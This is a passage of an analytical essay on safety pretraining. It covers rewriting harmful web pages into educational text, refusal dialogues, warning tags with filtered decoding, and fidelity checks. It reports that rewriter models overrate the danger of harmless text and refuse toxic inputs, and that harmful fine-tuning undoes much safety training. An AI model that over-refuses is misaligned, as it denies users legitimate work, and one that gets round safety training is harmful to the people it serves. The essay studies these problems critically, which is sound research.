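Llama 3.1-8B rewrites the pages with scores of 1 to 3, using a prompt picked at random for each page. The paper mentions 12 prompts but prints only seven, which are for a podcast episode, a textbook chapter, a teacher's script, a TED-style talk, a conversation between a parent and a child, a conversation between two friends, and a YouTube video for children. The resulting corpus, SafeWeb, contains about 100 billion tokens.

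Most of the prompts tell the rewriter to keep all the main ideas, rephrase or remove harmful wording, explain why a sensitive idea is sensitive, and make every sentence safe to read on its own. In one published example, the source is an archive page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. In the rewrite, a child asks about the picture and a parent explains that lynchings were connected to racism. The excerpt printed in the paper does not mention Duluth or the year.

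The team developed these prompts by trial and error. In an early version, they asked a larger Llama model to summarize the main points without explicit details, but the results left out too much. In a second version, they asked for a disclaimer and an educational context, which produced wordy text that still omitted key points. Asking for a script that a teacher could read aloud to young students worked best. The team also showed outputs to GPT-4o and had it suggest better prompts.

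The rule about isolated sentences, the most unusual part of the method, was meant to prevent a line taken out of context from traumatizing a reader or serving as propaganda. It also suits the way language models learn. If a rewrite contains "The vaccine was designed to kill people. That is false," the correction comes too late to affect how the model predicts the first sentence. "It is false that the vaccine was designed to kill people" follows the rule, and the model learns to predict the claim after words that deny it.

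The same rule can make alarming facts harder to state. "Officials stopped the vaccinations because people were developing Guillain-Barré syndrome" is accurate, but someone could quote it alone to frighten people away from vaccines. A rewriter that applied the rule strictly would have to add the size of the risk to the same sentence or leave the fact out.

It isn't clear how often Llama followed the rule. Maini and colleagues found that phrases from lists of harmful expressions appeared much less often in the rewritten text than in the originals, but a phrase count can't show whether each sentence is safe on its own. Some of the listed phrases, such as "suicide hotline" and "hate speech", would also appear in a good educational text.

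### The swine flu post as a podcast

The swine flu post scores 4, so the pipeline would not send it to these prompts. If a classifier had given it a 3, the podcast prompt could have produced something like this invented example:

> Welcome back, everyone. Today's topic is sensitive, because false rumors about vaccines can scare people away from care they need. In 1976, health officials in the United States vaccinated millions of people against swine flu. They stopped that December because a very small share of them developed a nerve illness called Guillain-Barré syndrome. Some people spread the false rumor that the vaccine's makers wanted to hurt people. Others insulted the nurses, which was unfair because the nurses were trying to help. It's good to ask questions about medicine, and a doctor can help you find answers you can trust.

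This version keeps the date and the true reason for ending the program. It also says that the rumor is false, which the podcast prompt doesn't require. The prompt tells the rewriter to remove or rephrase "propaganda-like content" and to explain why certain ideas are dangerous. None of the seven prompts asks it to check whether a claim is true. The following sentence would also satisfy the podcast prompt:

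> Some people worried that the vaccine was made to hurt them, and this is a sensitive idea because it can make others afraid.

A model that trains on this sentence learns that the rumor is upsetting, but not that it is wrong. The wording even presents the accusation as an understandable worry. A developer who wanted rewrites to correct misinformation would need to ask for corrections explicitly and use a rewriter that can supply the correct facts.

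### Refusal dialogues and moral lessons

For the actual post, the rewriter would instead invent a conversation. A user might ask an assistant to write a post claiming that the 1976 vaccine was a plot to kill people. The assistant would decline without judging the user, explain that the post would spread disinformation, and perhaps offer to summarize the vaccination program's history. Maini and colleagues call the collection of these dialogues RefuseWeb. To add variety, they replaced the labels "User" and "Assistant" with personal names or roles such as student and teacher.

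Llama then turns each dialogue into an article or paragraph for the Moral Education dataset. It is prompted to write in the third person and focus on the ethical principle instead of the particular request. The swine flu dialogue might become an article called "Why We Should Think Before Sharing Health Rumors".

By then the text is two steps away from the original post. The refusal prompt covers only the post's problematic elements, and the moral education prompt covers only the lesson. Neither includes an instruction to keep the true sentence about December 1976. For the worst pages, the pipeline therefore comes close to deleting the document and writing new safety training material on the same theme.

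The last component is the warning tag that the team inserted into unsafe passages. When the trained model writes, a decoding method called Safe Beam Search develops several candidate continuations at once. At each step, it calculates the probability that the tag would follow each candidate and uses this to detect harmful text. It discards the half with the highest tag probabilities, then keeps the most likely of the remaining candidates.

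### What each addition did

Maini and colleagues trained models on progressively richer mixes of data and instruction-tuned them all with safety examples. They then fine-tuned each model on harmless grade-school mathematics and measured the attack success rate.

| Training data | Attack success rate | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% | |
| Only pages with a score of 0 | 43.8% | +5.0 points |
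| Plus rewrites of pages with scores of 1 to 3 | 33.6% | −10.2 |
| Plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% | −8.5 |
| Plus moral lessons | 20.0% | −5.1 |
| Plus warning tags and filtered decoding | 8.4% | −11.6 |

By the paper's own figures, moral education brought the smallest gain of the four additions, although the paper says it brought the largest. The model that included moral education did have the lowest rate among the models without tags.

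The measured benefit of the rewrites depends on the baseline. They lowered the rate by 10.2 points relative to a model trained only on the safest pages. For a developer who currently trains on raw web text, the more relevant reduction is 5.2 points, from 38.8% to 33.6%, or about a sixth of the total reduction. Some of that could come from deleting the pages with scores of 4 and 5, which were in the raw-text model's training data but not in that of the model with rewrites.

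The paper gives one figure per model and reports no repeated pretraining runs. The fall from 38.8% to 8.4% is too large to dismiss as noise, and the rate fell with every addition. Differences of five points are less certain, including the gain from rewriting over raw text and the surprising finding that training on only the safest pages made the model less safe.

General ability hardly changed. The models averaged 42.8% on nine standard tests with raw text, 42.7% with the safest pages, 43.5% with rewrites, and 42.9% with refusals and moral lessons as well. But some of these tests were too hard to reveal a loss. All four models scored 27% to 29% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, and 19% to 21% on a five-option commonsense test, where guessing gives 20%.

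### What the ablation isolates

Unlike the model in the row above, the model trained on rewrites gets explanations of harm, but it also gets many billions of tokens of clean synthetic prose on subjects that the safest pages may not cover. Rephrased text often makes pretraining more effective, even when the text has nothing to do with safety. A model that learned more during pretraining might also retain its later safety training better.

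To isolate the effect of the educational framing, one could train three models on the same pages with scores of 1 to 3, using the originals for the first, neutral paraphrases for the second, and educational rewrites for the third, with everything else equal. If the educational rewrites gave a lower attack success rate than the paraphrases, the explanations of harm would account for the difference. Maini and colleagues did not make this comparison.

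An experiment with a different kind of safety text suggests that the control matters. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, started from one partly trained model with a billion parameters and made six copies. They trained each copy on 500 million tokens of a single kind of text:

- generic web pages
- web pages from a different quality filter
- writing about values and AI conduct
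- safety text
- mathematics
- synthetic textbooks

All six copies then went through the same instruction tuning, which taught them to refuse harmful requests, and the same preference training for helpfulness. The researchers repeated both stages with three random seeds.

Preference training made every copy refuse fewer harmful requests. The refusal rate fell by 32.2 percentage points in the copy trained on generic web pages and by 24.0 in the one trained on safety text. This 8.2-point difference was large compared with the standard deviation between seeds, which was 0.9 points. Training on the second kind of web text or on mathematics did not reduce the drop.

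Synthetic textbooks helped strongly on one of the three sets of harmful requests, somewhat on another, and little on the third, although they weren't about safety. Part of the benefit in Safety Pretraining could likewise come from the textbook style of the rewrites. The comparison is only suggestive, because the safety text that Lu and colleagues used contained harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and critiques of those answers rather than rewritten web pages.

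The refusal dialogues in Safety Pretraining are harder to count as evidence for rewriting documents. They train the model to decline harmful requests, which is almost exactly what the tests measure. The prompt for creating them lists most of the categories used by JailbreakBench, one of the four test sets. A developer could also write refusals to invented requests without starting from a harmful web page. The ablation doesn't show that the web pages made the dialogues better, though it does suggest that the effects of refusal training last longer when it begins in pretraining.

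The moral lessons raise a similar problem. Maini and colleagues interpret the drop from 25.1% to 20.0% as a sign that the model began to learn principles and not just rules. The drop could also mean that more safety text of any kind helps. Replacing the lessons with an equal amount of extra refusal dialogue would have tested this.

The last row combines three changes. Pretraining includes tagged unsafe text, 10% of the safety examples from one dataset carry the tag during instruction tuning, and the decoding method is different. Part of the final drop therefore comes from how the model's output was selected during generation. The headline result of 8.4% reflects the whole system, and a developer who adopted only the rewrites should expect a much smaller benefit.

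### Base models and harmless requests

Before any post-training, the safety-pretrained base model produced harmful completions for 11% of the test prompts, compared with 44% for the raw-text model. This is evidence that the new data affected the model directly, but it doesn't separate the effect of the rewrites from that of the other additions. A base model that has seen many refusal dialogues can also continue a harmful opening with a refusal.

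The judge is also instructed not to count text as harmful if it only discusses or analyzes a harmful behavior, so a model that began with the opening of a propaganda leaflet and drifted into a lesson about propaganda would count as safe. That is roughly the intended effect of educational rewriting, but it means the lower rate may partly reflect a change of genre.

Safety data can also make a model refuse reasonable requests. Maini and colleagues measured this with 300 harmless requests that look harmful, taken from a test called PHTest. GPT-4o-mini sorted the answers into helpful compliance, unhelpful compliance, partial refusal and full refusal. The paper describes the result inconsistently. The introduction mentions a modest loss of helpfulness through over-refusal, the results section reports no apparent loss of helpfulness, and a figure caption says that safety pretraining maintains or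 improves helpfulness.

In Lu and colleagues' experiment, the model trained on safety text refused more harmless or borderline requests than the one trained on web pages, and it scored about 0.9 points lower on four tests of general ability. A separate classifier measured at most a weak difference in how harmful the two models' answers were. Training on safety text preserved the tendency to refuse but did not clearly improve the model's ability to tell which requests to refuse.

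### When to introduce the rewritten text

Maini and his team added the new text from the beginning of pretraining. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), who include several members of that team, tested later starts in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, using the same datasets and model size. Each model trained on 600 billion tokens. One trained on the rewrites, refusals and moral lessons from the start. Two others trained only on safe pages at first, with the new text added after 20% or 60% of the tokens (120 billion or 360 billion). A fourth trained only on safe pages.

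The researchers ran the experiment both with and without warning tags. They also compared ordinary sampling, which picks each token at random from the ten most likely, with filtered decoding, which relies on the tags. The safest starting point depended on the decoding method.

| What they tested | Safest start with ordinary sampling | Safest start with filtered decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
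| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After fine-tuning on mathematics | About 20% | 0% |
| Resistance to an automated attack | No clear difference | 20% or 60% |

With ordinary sampling, the base model trained only on safe pages was the least safe of the four. This result agrees with the earlier ablation, but the two used the same corpus and had some researchers in common.

Sam and colleagues suggest that a model benefits from learning general language before it trains on safety text, because early safety text might teach it only shallow rules. For filtered decoding, they think an early start gives the model more time to associate the tag with harmful material. The second explanation seems stronger, because filtered decoding depends directly on the model's estimate of when the tag would appear. However, that explanation doesn't fit the results under attack, where later starts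 did better with filtered decoding.

The main weakness is that models that started earlier also saw more safety text. The model that began at 0% trained on 600 billion tokens of the modified mix, while the one that began at 60% trained on 240 billion. The researchers acknowledge this but argue that the amount alone can't explain the results, because more safety text did not consistently make the models safer.

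That reply rules out the simplest alternative, that every additional token of safety text helps. A moderate amount could still work best, with too little teaching the model less and too much crowding out other useful text. Giving every model the same quantity of safety text at different points would separate timing from amount. The paper's error bars for attack success rates come from sampling five sets of answers from each model, so they show how much a given model's answers vary but not how much a second pretraining run would differ. A single run occupied 32 large graphics processors for about a week, which probably explains why the runs weren't repeated.

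Lu and colleagues held the amount of safety text constant by training two copies of their model on the same web text and safety text in opposite orders. After preference training, the refusal rate of the copy that saw the safety text last had fallen by an average of about 21 points across three test sets. The rate had fallen by about 36 points for the copy that saw it first, similar to the drop in copies trained on web text alone. This may help explain the earlier results, because in the study by Sam and colleagues, every model except the one trained only on safe pages was still training on safety text when pretraining ended.

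It also suggests a cheaper approach, in which a developer adds safety text only near the end of pretraining. But the benefit shrank as the safety text became a smaller share of the model's training data. When the 500 million tokens equaled about 1% of prior training, they preserved 9.1 points of refusal. After four trillion tokens of prior training, the same amount preserved about half a point. A large developer would still need a substantial corpus, since 1% of four trillion tokens is 40 billion.

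The timing study also tested whether models can recognize unsafe text, which the experiments with detoxified text had not done. Sam and colleagues trained probes, like those in the 4chan experiment, to tell safe web pages from unsafe ones using the activations in a model's final layer. The probes did slightly better when the rewrites and refusals had entered training earlier, and clearly better when the data also included tagged text. Models trained on rewrites seem to keep, and perhaps improve, their internal distinction between safe and unsafe pages. The gain without tags was small, though, and a model whose activations distinguish safe pages from unsafe ones may still label a page incorrectly when asked.

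The earlier starts didn't make the models noticeably less helpful. With ordinary sampling, models that began at 0% or 20% complied slightly more often with harmless requests. With filtered decoding they refused slightly more often, but a larger share of their answers were helpful. The average on seven tests of general ability was 37.2% for the earliest start and 36.1% for safe pages only, and most of the difference came from one trivia test.

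### Replication and reuse

Maini and colleagues released their classifier, the SafeWeb corpus, the refusal dialogues, the moral lessons, the tests for base models, and a trained model, SafeLM-1.7B, so other groups could check the result without repeating the pretraining.

*Can Native Safety Travel?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared SafeLM with the public SmolLM2 model of the same size, after both had received the same kind of safety post-training. It measured the average attack success rate before and after fine-tuning on mathematics, using the same four test sets as the original team.

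| Model | Before | After | Average on four tests of general ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeLM | 0.16% | 0.80% | 27.4% |
| SmolLM2 | 2.58% | 14.16% | 48.0% |

A different group thus confirmed that the published model keeps its safety training much better than an ordinary one. The absolute rates are far lower than in the original paper, where even the full system reached 8.4% after the same kind of fine-tuning. The two papers' figures therefore can't be compared directly, even though both use the same test sets and judge.

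Shang and colleagues are probably mistaken in attributing SafeLM's low general scores to safety pretraining. On MMLU, SafeLM scored 26.6% and SmolLM2 scored 49.6%, but the model that Maini and his team trained on raw web text scored only 27.4%. Most of the gap seems to come from the amount and quality of training, as SmolLM2 was trained on about 11 trillion tokens, far more than SafeLM. These differences also weaken the safety comparison between the two models. The original ablation is better evidence of how the treatment of harmful pages affects safety.

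SafeLM also remained much safer than SmolLM2 when the fine-tuning data contained harmful answers, though both models became less safe. On a different set of test questions, SafeLM gave unsafe answers to 23.2% when a fifth of the fine-tuning examples were harmful, and to 40.8% when two fifths were. SmolLM2 gave unsafe answers to 57.4% when only a tenth of the examples were harmful. Rewriting and the accompanying refusals make safety training more durable, but someone with access to the weights can still undo much of it.

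The same researchers also transferred some of SafeLM's safety to other models. A second model writes responses to prompts from SafeWeb, RefuseWeb and Moral Education, and training moves its next-token probabilities toward SafeLM's at each position. It also trains on ordinary instruction data to preserve its general ability. After fine-tuning on mathematics, a SmolLM2 model trained this way had an attack success rate of 5.2%, compared with 14.2% for one given ordinary safety training. Its general scores stayed at about 48%.

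To check whether the prompts alone were responsible, the researchers repeated the procedure with a teacher that had received safety training only after pretraining. The resulting model's rate was 15.8%, no better than with ordinary safety training. The benefit therefore depends on what SafeLM learned in pretraining, though this test doesn't show whether that came from the rewrites, the refusals or the moral lessons. With Llama-3-8B as the second model, the rate after fine-tuning was 11.9%, compared with 16.7% for ordinary safety training.

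That reuses a small safety-pretrained model but doesn't test rewriting at a larger scale. The published pretraining runs with educational rewrites appear to stop at 1.7 billion parameters. The existing results don't show how rewriting would affect larger models, which may need the explanations less, because they learn more about harmful subjects from the rest of their data, or may make better use of them.

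Some researchers doubt that rewriting would be enough even if it worked at scale. *Beyond Safe Data* argues that making each document safe doesn't make the model safe, because the model can combine harmless pieces of knowledge into harmful behavior. Its method instead inserts short reflections on the safety of the preceding text. At least one recent developer has relied on removal. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that the model's safety work consisted of filtering the pretraining data and safety-focused post-training, with software that detected, removed or redacted unwanted content.

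## What rewriting loses, distorts and adds

Maini and colleagues print one before-and-after pair to show how well their rewriting works. It turns the caption of a Duluth lynching postcard into a conversation between a parent and a child. The original caption says that two of the Black victims are still hanging while the third is on the ground, and that lynching postcards were popular souvenirs in the United States.

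| Detail | Caption | Printed part of the rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Duluth, Minnesota | "our country" |
| Date | 1920 | "a long time ago" |
| Victims | Three Black people | "some people" |
| Scene | Two hanging, one on the ground | People hanging from trees |
| Trade in postcards | Popular souvenirs | A postcard, but nothing about souvenirs |
| Name of the crime | Lynching | Lynching |
| Cause | Not stated | Racism and a lack of respect |

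In the printed part of the conversation, nobody says that anyone died. The parent speaks of "very hurtful things" and blames racism without mentioning that the victims were Black. Some of these details may appear later in the conversation. The caption doesn't say what the victims were hanging from, so the trees are Llama's addition, probably because descriptions of lynchings so often mention them.

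The rewrite improves the page by dropping the comment box and sign-in message, and by connecting lynching with racism, which the caption only implies. But under the prompt for parent-and-child conversations, the rewriter must not omit any of the original ideas, so the losses are failures by the method's own standard. These losses matter most for events that few other pages record.

### Six ways a rewrite can fail

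The swine flu post could go wrong in similar ways. The rewrites in this table are invented.

| Failure | Possible rewrite |
|---|---|
| Omitted fact | Officials stopped the swine flu vaccinations in December 1976. Some people falsely claim that the makers designed the vaccine to kill. |
| Invented fact | Officials stopped the vaccinations in December 1976 after Guillain-Barré syndrome killed thousands of people. |
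| Softened or reversed stance | Some people wondered whether the swine flu vaccine was right for them, and they were grateful to the nurses. |
| Vague claim | A vaccination campaign once ended early because of health concerns. |
| Refusal | I can't help with content that spreads false claims about vaccines. |
| Narrowed voice | Welcome back, everyone! Today we're going to talk about a sensitive topic. |

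Leaving out Guillain-Barré syndrome, the true reason officials stopped the program, makes the rumor that the makers committed murder more plausible. Readers still learn about the rumor and that the program was stopped, but they see no innocent reason for stopping it.

The invented death toll is far too high, since the published risk estimate implies only about 450 extra cases of the syndrome in the whole program. The vague sentence has no errors, but nobody could check it because it doesn't name a disease, country or year.

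Educational rewriting is supposed to reject false claims, so a change of stance can be correct. The rewrite fails if it misreports what the writer claimed, for example by turning an accusation of mass murder into a personal doubt. The most harmful reversal would occur if a classifier flagged an article that debunks a rumor and the rewriter dropped the word "not", turning a correction into misinformation.

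A refusal leaves out everything the post said and adds text unrelated to the history. The podcast greeting would be harmless in a single document, but it becomes a problem when thousands of rewritten posts by different people all begin that way.

### Measuring fidelity

One way to check a rewrite is to test for entailment, using a model to judge whether one text implies another. The rewriter may have invented any sentence that the source doesn't imply, and may have left out any source sentence that the rewrite doesn't imply.

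A related method breaks each text into separate claims and counts them:

claim recall = source claims that the rewrite supports / all source claims

invention rate = rewrite claims that the source does not support / all rewrite claims

These measures work for quality rephrasing, but they penalize good rewrites of harmful text. The swine flu post makes four claims: officials stopped the program in December 1976, they did so because of Guillain-Barré syndrome, the makers designed the vaccine to kill, and the nurses were brainless. A polite paraphrase that repeats all four has a recall of 100%. A good educational rewrite supports the two true claims and contradicts the other two, so its recall is 50%. Its corrections also count as inventions, because they aren't in the post.

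For educational rewriting, a developer should calculate recall over the true claims only and check additions against outside knowledge. The educational rewrite would then have a recall of 100%. But a person or model would first have to decide which claims are true, and that takes the knowledge that a weak rewriter lacks.

Question answering is another option. *Fidelity Probes for Specification--Code Alignment* (2026) applies it to software, but it would also suit web text. A model writes questions and reference answers from the original. In a second call, a model answers the questions using only the derived text, and marks a question as uncertain if the text doesn't contain enough information. A comparison step then checks whether these answers agree with the reference answers.

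The comparison step can miss vagueness. In the software study, it may accept a general statement that a program checks a limit, even if the statement omits the exact limit. For the swine flu post, a similarly lenient comparison might accept "health concerns" as the reason the program stopped. The questions also have to come from a source other than the rewriter, unlike those in the 4chan quiz.

Embedding similarity is cheaper because it needs no claims or questions. BERTScore, a common version, gives every token a vector that depends on its context, then looks for the closest match in the other text:

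precision = average, over the rewrite's tokens, of the best cosine with any source token

recall = average, over the source's tokens, of the best cosine with any rewrite token

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

*ReScraper* (2026) describes a system that extracts, cleans and sometimes rewrites web pages. It reports a mean F1 of 0.89 between rewrites and sources, based on the similarity of their token vectors, with almost all rewrites scoring above 0.80. These scores can't establish the paper's conclusion that the system preserves a page's content, because a rewrite can change the meaning and still score highly. Suppose a 300-token page loses the word "not", and the closest remaining match for that token has a cosine similarity of 0.5 instead of 1. If the other vectors barely change, recall falls by less than 0.002, even though the missing word may reverse the meaning of a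 sentence.

Simple counts can catch some errors that similarity scores miss. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) compares 91,953 rewritten scientific abstracts with their originals, using a human check of a sample and four automatic measures, including the share of numerals that each rewrite keeps. For each of the 23 model versions, at least half of the rewrites kept every numeral. The same count would have detected the missing "1920" in the Duluth rewrite, but not the missing victims, because their number isn't written as a numeral in the caption.

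### Published error rates

Researchers have measured errors in ordinary rephrased text, but there seem to be no comparable figures for rewritten harmful pages. The most direct evidence comes from French medical text. In *Where Does the Signal Live?*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) had a language model rephrase web pages for training medical text encoders, which are models that analyze text rather than write it. They discarded pages with too little medical content, partly to keep the rephrasing model from making things up, and told it not to invent medical facts, values or entities.

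A judge model then checked 501 pairs of sources and rewrites:

| Error | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Invented facts | 9.0% |
| Changed clinical relations | 3.6% |
| Altered negation | 1.6% |
| Any of these | 10.4% |

The overall rate has a sampling margin of error of about 2.7 percentage points either way, not counting mistakes by the judge. If the sample is representative, about 1.2 million of the 13.6 million rephrased documents in the released corpus contain an invented fact.

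Huang and colleagues describe rewrites that, among other errors, invented material when the source was thin and stated claims with more certainty than the source did. Many harmful pages are short posts, so thin sources are common among them. For the Duluth page, for example, the rewriter had to stretch a few sentences into a long conversation. Rewriters could therefore invent material more often for harmful pages than for medical ones, though educational rewriting also adds material on purpose.

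*RePro* (Yu and Xiong, 2025) used 30,000 web documents to count omissions, which the medical audit did not do. It checked whether the rephrased version of each document supported, omitted or contradicted each key point in the original. Its own rewriter supported 95% of the points. The paper reports that this rewriter reduced omissions by up to 92% compared with two methods that rely on prompts alone, ReWire and the Wikipedia-style rephrasing from *Rephrasing the Web*. For example, if the rewriter omitted 4% of the points, a 92% reduction would mean that the worse of those two methods omitted half.

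Yu and Xiong got this result by using reinforcement learning to train a small model as the rewriter. It is rewarded for improving a page's quality score. Three more rewards, for fidelity, require a BERTScore of at least 0.65, the same structure as the original, and at most 1.25 times its length. Models trained on a mix of original and rephrased text also did better on 22 tests when the rephrased text came from this rewriter than when it came from either of the prompted ones.

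These rewards would discourage educational rewriting. The swine flu post has 35 words and the educational version shown earlier has 51, so the rewriter would lose its length reward for adding the correction. A developer would have to replace that reward with one for accurate corrections, which is much harder to compute.

A more restrictive approach limits the model to editing the existing text. ProX, which Yu and Xiong included in their comparison, has a model produce small programs that make edits such as deleting or normalizing text. In their tests with models of 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters, it did about as well as ReWire, whose rewriter has 70 billion. Such a program could keep the first sentence of the swine flu post word for word and delete the rest, without inventing a death toll. But it couldn't add an explanation of why the rumor is false.

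Large developers publish less about errors. *Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot AI's technical report on a trillion-parameter model, describes a fidelity check that compares each rephrased passage with its source for "semantic alignment". It calls this an initial quality control step but gives no error rate. If the check is a similarity score, it would have the same trouble with negation as BERTScore. To avoid losing information from long documents, the developers also split them into pieces and had the rewriter rephrase each piece using the earlier context. The report lists factual accuracy, hallucination and unintended toxicity among the unsolved problems of using synthetic data at scale.

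### What the factual recall tests show

Rephrasing can improve a model's memory for facts despite such errors. Moonshot AI tested an early version of Kimi K2 on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The model answered 23.8% correctly after training ten times on the original encyclopedia text, 27.4% after training ten times on one rephrased version, and 28.9% after training once on each of ten rephrased versions. But these were neutral rewrites of good reference text. The score also counts correct answers, so the model could have learned some false facts from the rewrites and still improved overall.

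The closest evidence on educational rewriting comes from two studies that tested models on TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions. Their results appear to conflict, even though the models were the same size and had similar training data.

| Training data | Maini and colleagues | Sam and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Raw web text | 35.2% | |
| Safe pages only | 34.6% | 6.0% |
| Safe pages and rewrites | 33.0% | |
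| The same plus refusals and moral lessons | 33.3% | 12.7% |
| These additions after 20% of training | | 10.0% |
| These additions after 60% of training | | 5.8% |

The two columns can't be compared directly. Models trained with essentially the same additions from the start scored 33.3% in Maini and colleagues' study and 12.7% in Sam and colleagues', so something besides the treatment of harmful pages must account for most of the gap. The most likely cause is the test format. Sam and colleagues gave their models no example questions before the test. Without examples, a base model that could answer correctly may still continue with text that the scoring doesn't accept. A few worked examples would show it the expected format, and if Maini and colleagues supplied some, that would explain their higher scores.

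This also makes the rise from 6.0% to 12.7% hard to interpret. The additions contain many question-and-answer conversations, which could have taught the model to answer questions without teaching it more facts. That explanation isn't complete, because the model that started after 60% of training also saw many such conversations and scored no better than the one trained only on safe pages.

In Maini and colleagues' results, restricting the corpus to safe pages accounts for 0.6 points of the 2.2-point drop on TriviaQA, and adding the rewrites accounts for the other 1.6. TriviaQA has thousands of questions, so the choice of questions is unlikely to explain the whole drop, but differences between training runs might. The model trained only on safe pages did slightly better on this test than the one also trained on rewrites, although Maini and colleagues argue that training only on safe pages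 risks a significant loss of factual coverage.

The Duluth example suggests a possible reason. Trivia questions often ask for names, places and numbers, which the rewrite replaced with general phrases. If the rewrites displaced more specific text in training, the model would have had fewer chances to learn such details.

Neither study tested models on facts from the harmful pages themselves. Researchers could do this by writing questions from the original flagged pages, without using the rewriter, and giving them to models trained on the originals, on the rewrites and on neither. Every model would need the same example questions to reduce the effect of familiarity with conversations.

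### Fewer voices

A corpus can lose variety even if each rewrite is accurate. Maini and colleagues' prompts all address middle school students, and five of the seven they print require a positive, reassuring or constructive ending. The resulting corpus probably contains many texts in which an adult calmly explains a painful subject to children. A survivor's angry account, a detailed history and a piece of propaganda would all become similar lessons.

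Varying the requested format helps only if the formats differ enough. Huang and colleagues note that a rewriter asked to choose a genre and an audience together can keep choosing the same few pairs, especially in a narrow field. They had it propose genres and audiences separately and combine them into plausible pairs, then they picked one pair at random. They also varied how formal the text was and how many abbreviations it used. For harmful pages, a developer could ask for court reports, oral histories and encyclopedia entries as well as podcasts for children.

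A rewrite of a real document keeps some of the source's variety. The rewritten 4chan posts, for example, shared few word pairs with one another. But posts about different subjects can still express the same attitude. The rewriter may also add its own biases, as Trhlik and colleagues suggested.

### When losses accumulate

The loss of variety can get worse if a model trained on rewrites is later used to produce more of them. Yu and Xiong cite work by Shumailov and colleagues (2024) in which models degenerated quickly when each one trained on its predecessor's output, an effect called model collapse. One explanation is that synthetic text underrepresents rare knowledge, so each model learns less of it than the one before.

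A simple calculation shows how original text limits the loss. Let f₀ be the frequency of some rare kind of content in human writing, and suppose that each generation of rewriting loses a share s of it. If a share r of the training text is original, the frequency in the next generation is

f(next) = r × f₀ + (1 − r) × (1 − s) × f(current)

Suppose s is 20%. With no original text, 33% of the rare content is left after five generations and 11% after ten. If half of the text is original, the frequency never falls below 83% of its starting value. If a tenth is original, it settles at about 36%. In this model, including some original text in every generation prevents complete loss, but a small share still allows a large decline.

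The original text also has to contain the relevant content. If the developer rewrites every abusive page that the classifier finds, r is close to zero for abusive writing, no matter how much other human text the corpus contains. General tests might not detect that loss.

If developers always rewrite the original human pages rather than earlier models' output, the 20% loss in this example happens once and doesn't compound. They would have to store those pages, including the harmful ones, because newer web crawls also contain such output.

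### Do rewriters fail most on the worst pages?

Llama 3.1-8B, which wrote Maini and colleagues' educational text, refused 41% of the toxic sentences in Yu, Zhao and colleagues' test when it had no examples to follow. Maini and colleagues also found that the Llama models they tried as safety classifiers overrated the danger of harmless text, and they attribute this to "over-alignment". A model with this tendency may also remove too much when it rewrites a sensitive page.

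An average error rate could hide frequent failures on the most abusive pages. If a rewriter fails on 1% of mildly unsafe pages and 41% of severely abusive ones, and the abusive pages make up 5% of the total, the overall failure rate is only 3%. Developers should therefore report fidelity separately for each safety score.

Rewriters don't always refuse, however. Gemini rewrote the 4chan posts, and Claude rewrote documents about biological threats. The wording of the prompt may also reduce refusals. In the teacher's script prompt that worked best during development, Maini and colleagues told the rewriter that "avoidance is not a solution to safe upbringing" and that it should rephrase ideas instead of eliminating them. The rewriter may still refuse to produce the refusal dialogues used for the worst pages, because it has to write the harmful request.

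Open refusals are also fairly easy to remove, because they tend to use a few standard phrases. Quiet softening is harder to detect, and a search for refusals would not find the Duluth rewrite, which is fluent, polite and on topic. A developer could catch such cases by checking whether the rewrite keeps the original's names, dates and numbers, and by having people compare a sample of the worst pages with their rewrites. If a rewrite fails these checks, deleting the document would at least avoid teaching the model a distorted version of it.

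## Leaving the document intact and adding commentary

A developer who keeps the document word for word and adds a comment avoids the errors that rewriting can introduce, such as a dropped date, an invented death toll or a softened accusation. A comment can also identify a false claim or an insult and explain what is wrong with it, whereas the warning tag in Safety Pretraining only marks a passage as unsafe. However, the model still trains on the harmful words as well as on the comment.

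### The ideas behind the method

The largest test of commentary grew out of the essay *From Model Training to Model Raising* by Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025). Like Maini and colleagues, they object to leaving values until after pretraining. They propose presenting the whole corpus as the experience of a single first-person narrator. Before the text of *Moby Dick*, the narrator would mention reading it today, and a biography of a scientist who faked data would include the narrator's thoughts on where the lies led. Other texts would become conversations with a teacher or a grandfather, and simple material would come before hard ethical dilemmas.

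Existing AI assistants would write the commentary. Users can trick these assistants into misbehaving, but Aydin and colleagues argue that this hardly matters here because nobody would be trying to trick them while they produce training data.

The essay contains no experiments. Its central expectation, that a model would have difficulty using its knowledge against values it learned at the same time, rests partly on an analogy with raising children. Aydin and colleagues acknowledge that a developer would have to choose the values before training, and that the resulting base model would be harder to adapt to other products. *Formal Raising* (2026) adds that the proposal leaves open how to inspect or check the values a model has absorbed.

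The other source is a theory about assistants. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that a model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and that post-training brings out and refines one of them as the assistant. If this is right, the characters in the corpus limit what the assistant can be, and a developer could improve the assistant by writing a better character into the corpus.

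### How the reflections enter the text

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues tried this in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026). Three of the essay's five authors took part. The team drew 500 billion tokens from Dolma 3, an open corpus, and scored each document with the classifier from Safety Pretraining. They annotated every document that scored 3 or higher, which came to 5.5% of the tokens, and an equal amount of harmless text, so that commentary would not appear only beside harmful material. In all, they annotated 51.4 million documents, about a tenth of the total.

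The comments follow a written constitution of 35 articles on subjects such as dignity, honesty and the use of power. The team wrote it with the help of AI agents and took inspiration from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. A language model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, receives the constitution and the beginning of a document, then writes a first-person reflection that cites relevant articles by number. Reflections average 53 tokens. For harmless text, the team prompts the model to write a single very short sentence. The reflections make up only 0.55% of the training text, though the model has to process part of every annotated document to write them.

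A reflection on the swine flu post might read like this invented one, with article numbers added:

> The claim that the vaccine's makers wanted to kill people comes with no evidence, and I don't want to treat it as fact. Calling the nurses cattle denies them the respect everyone deserves.

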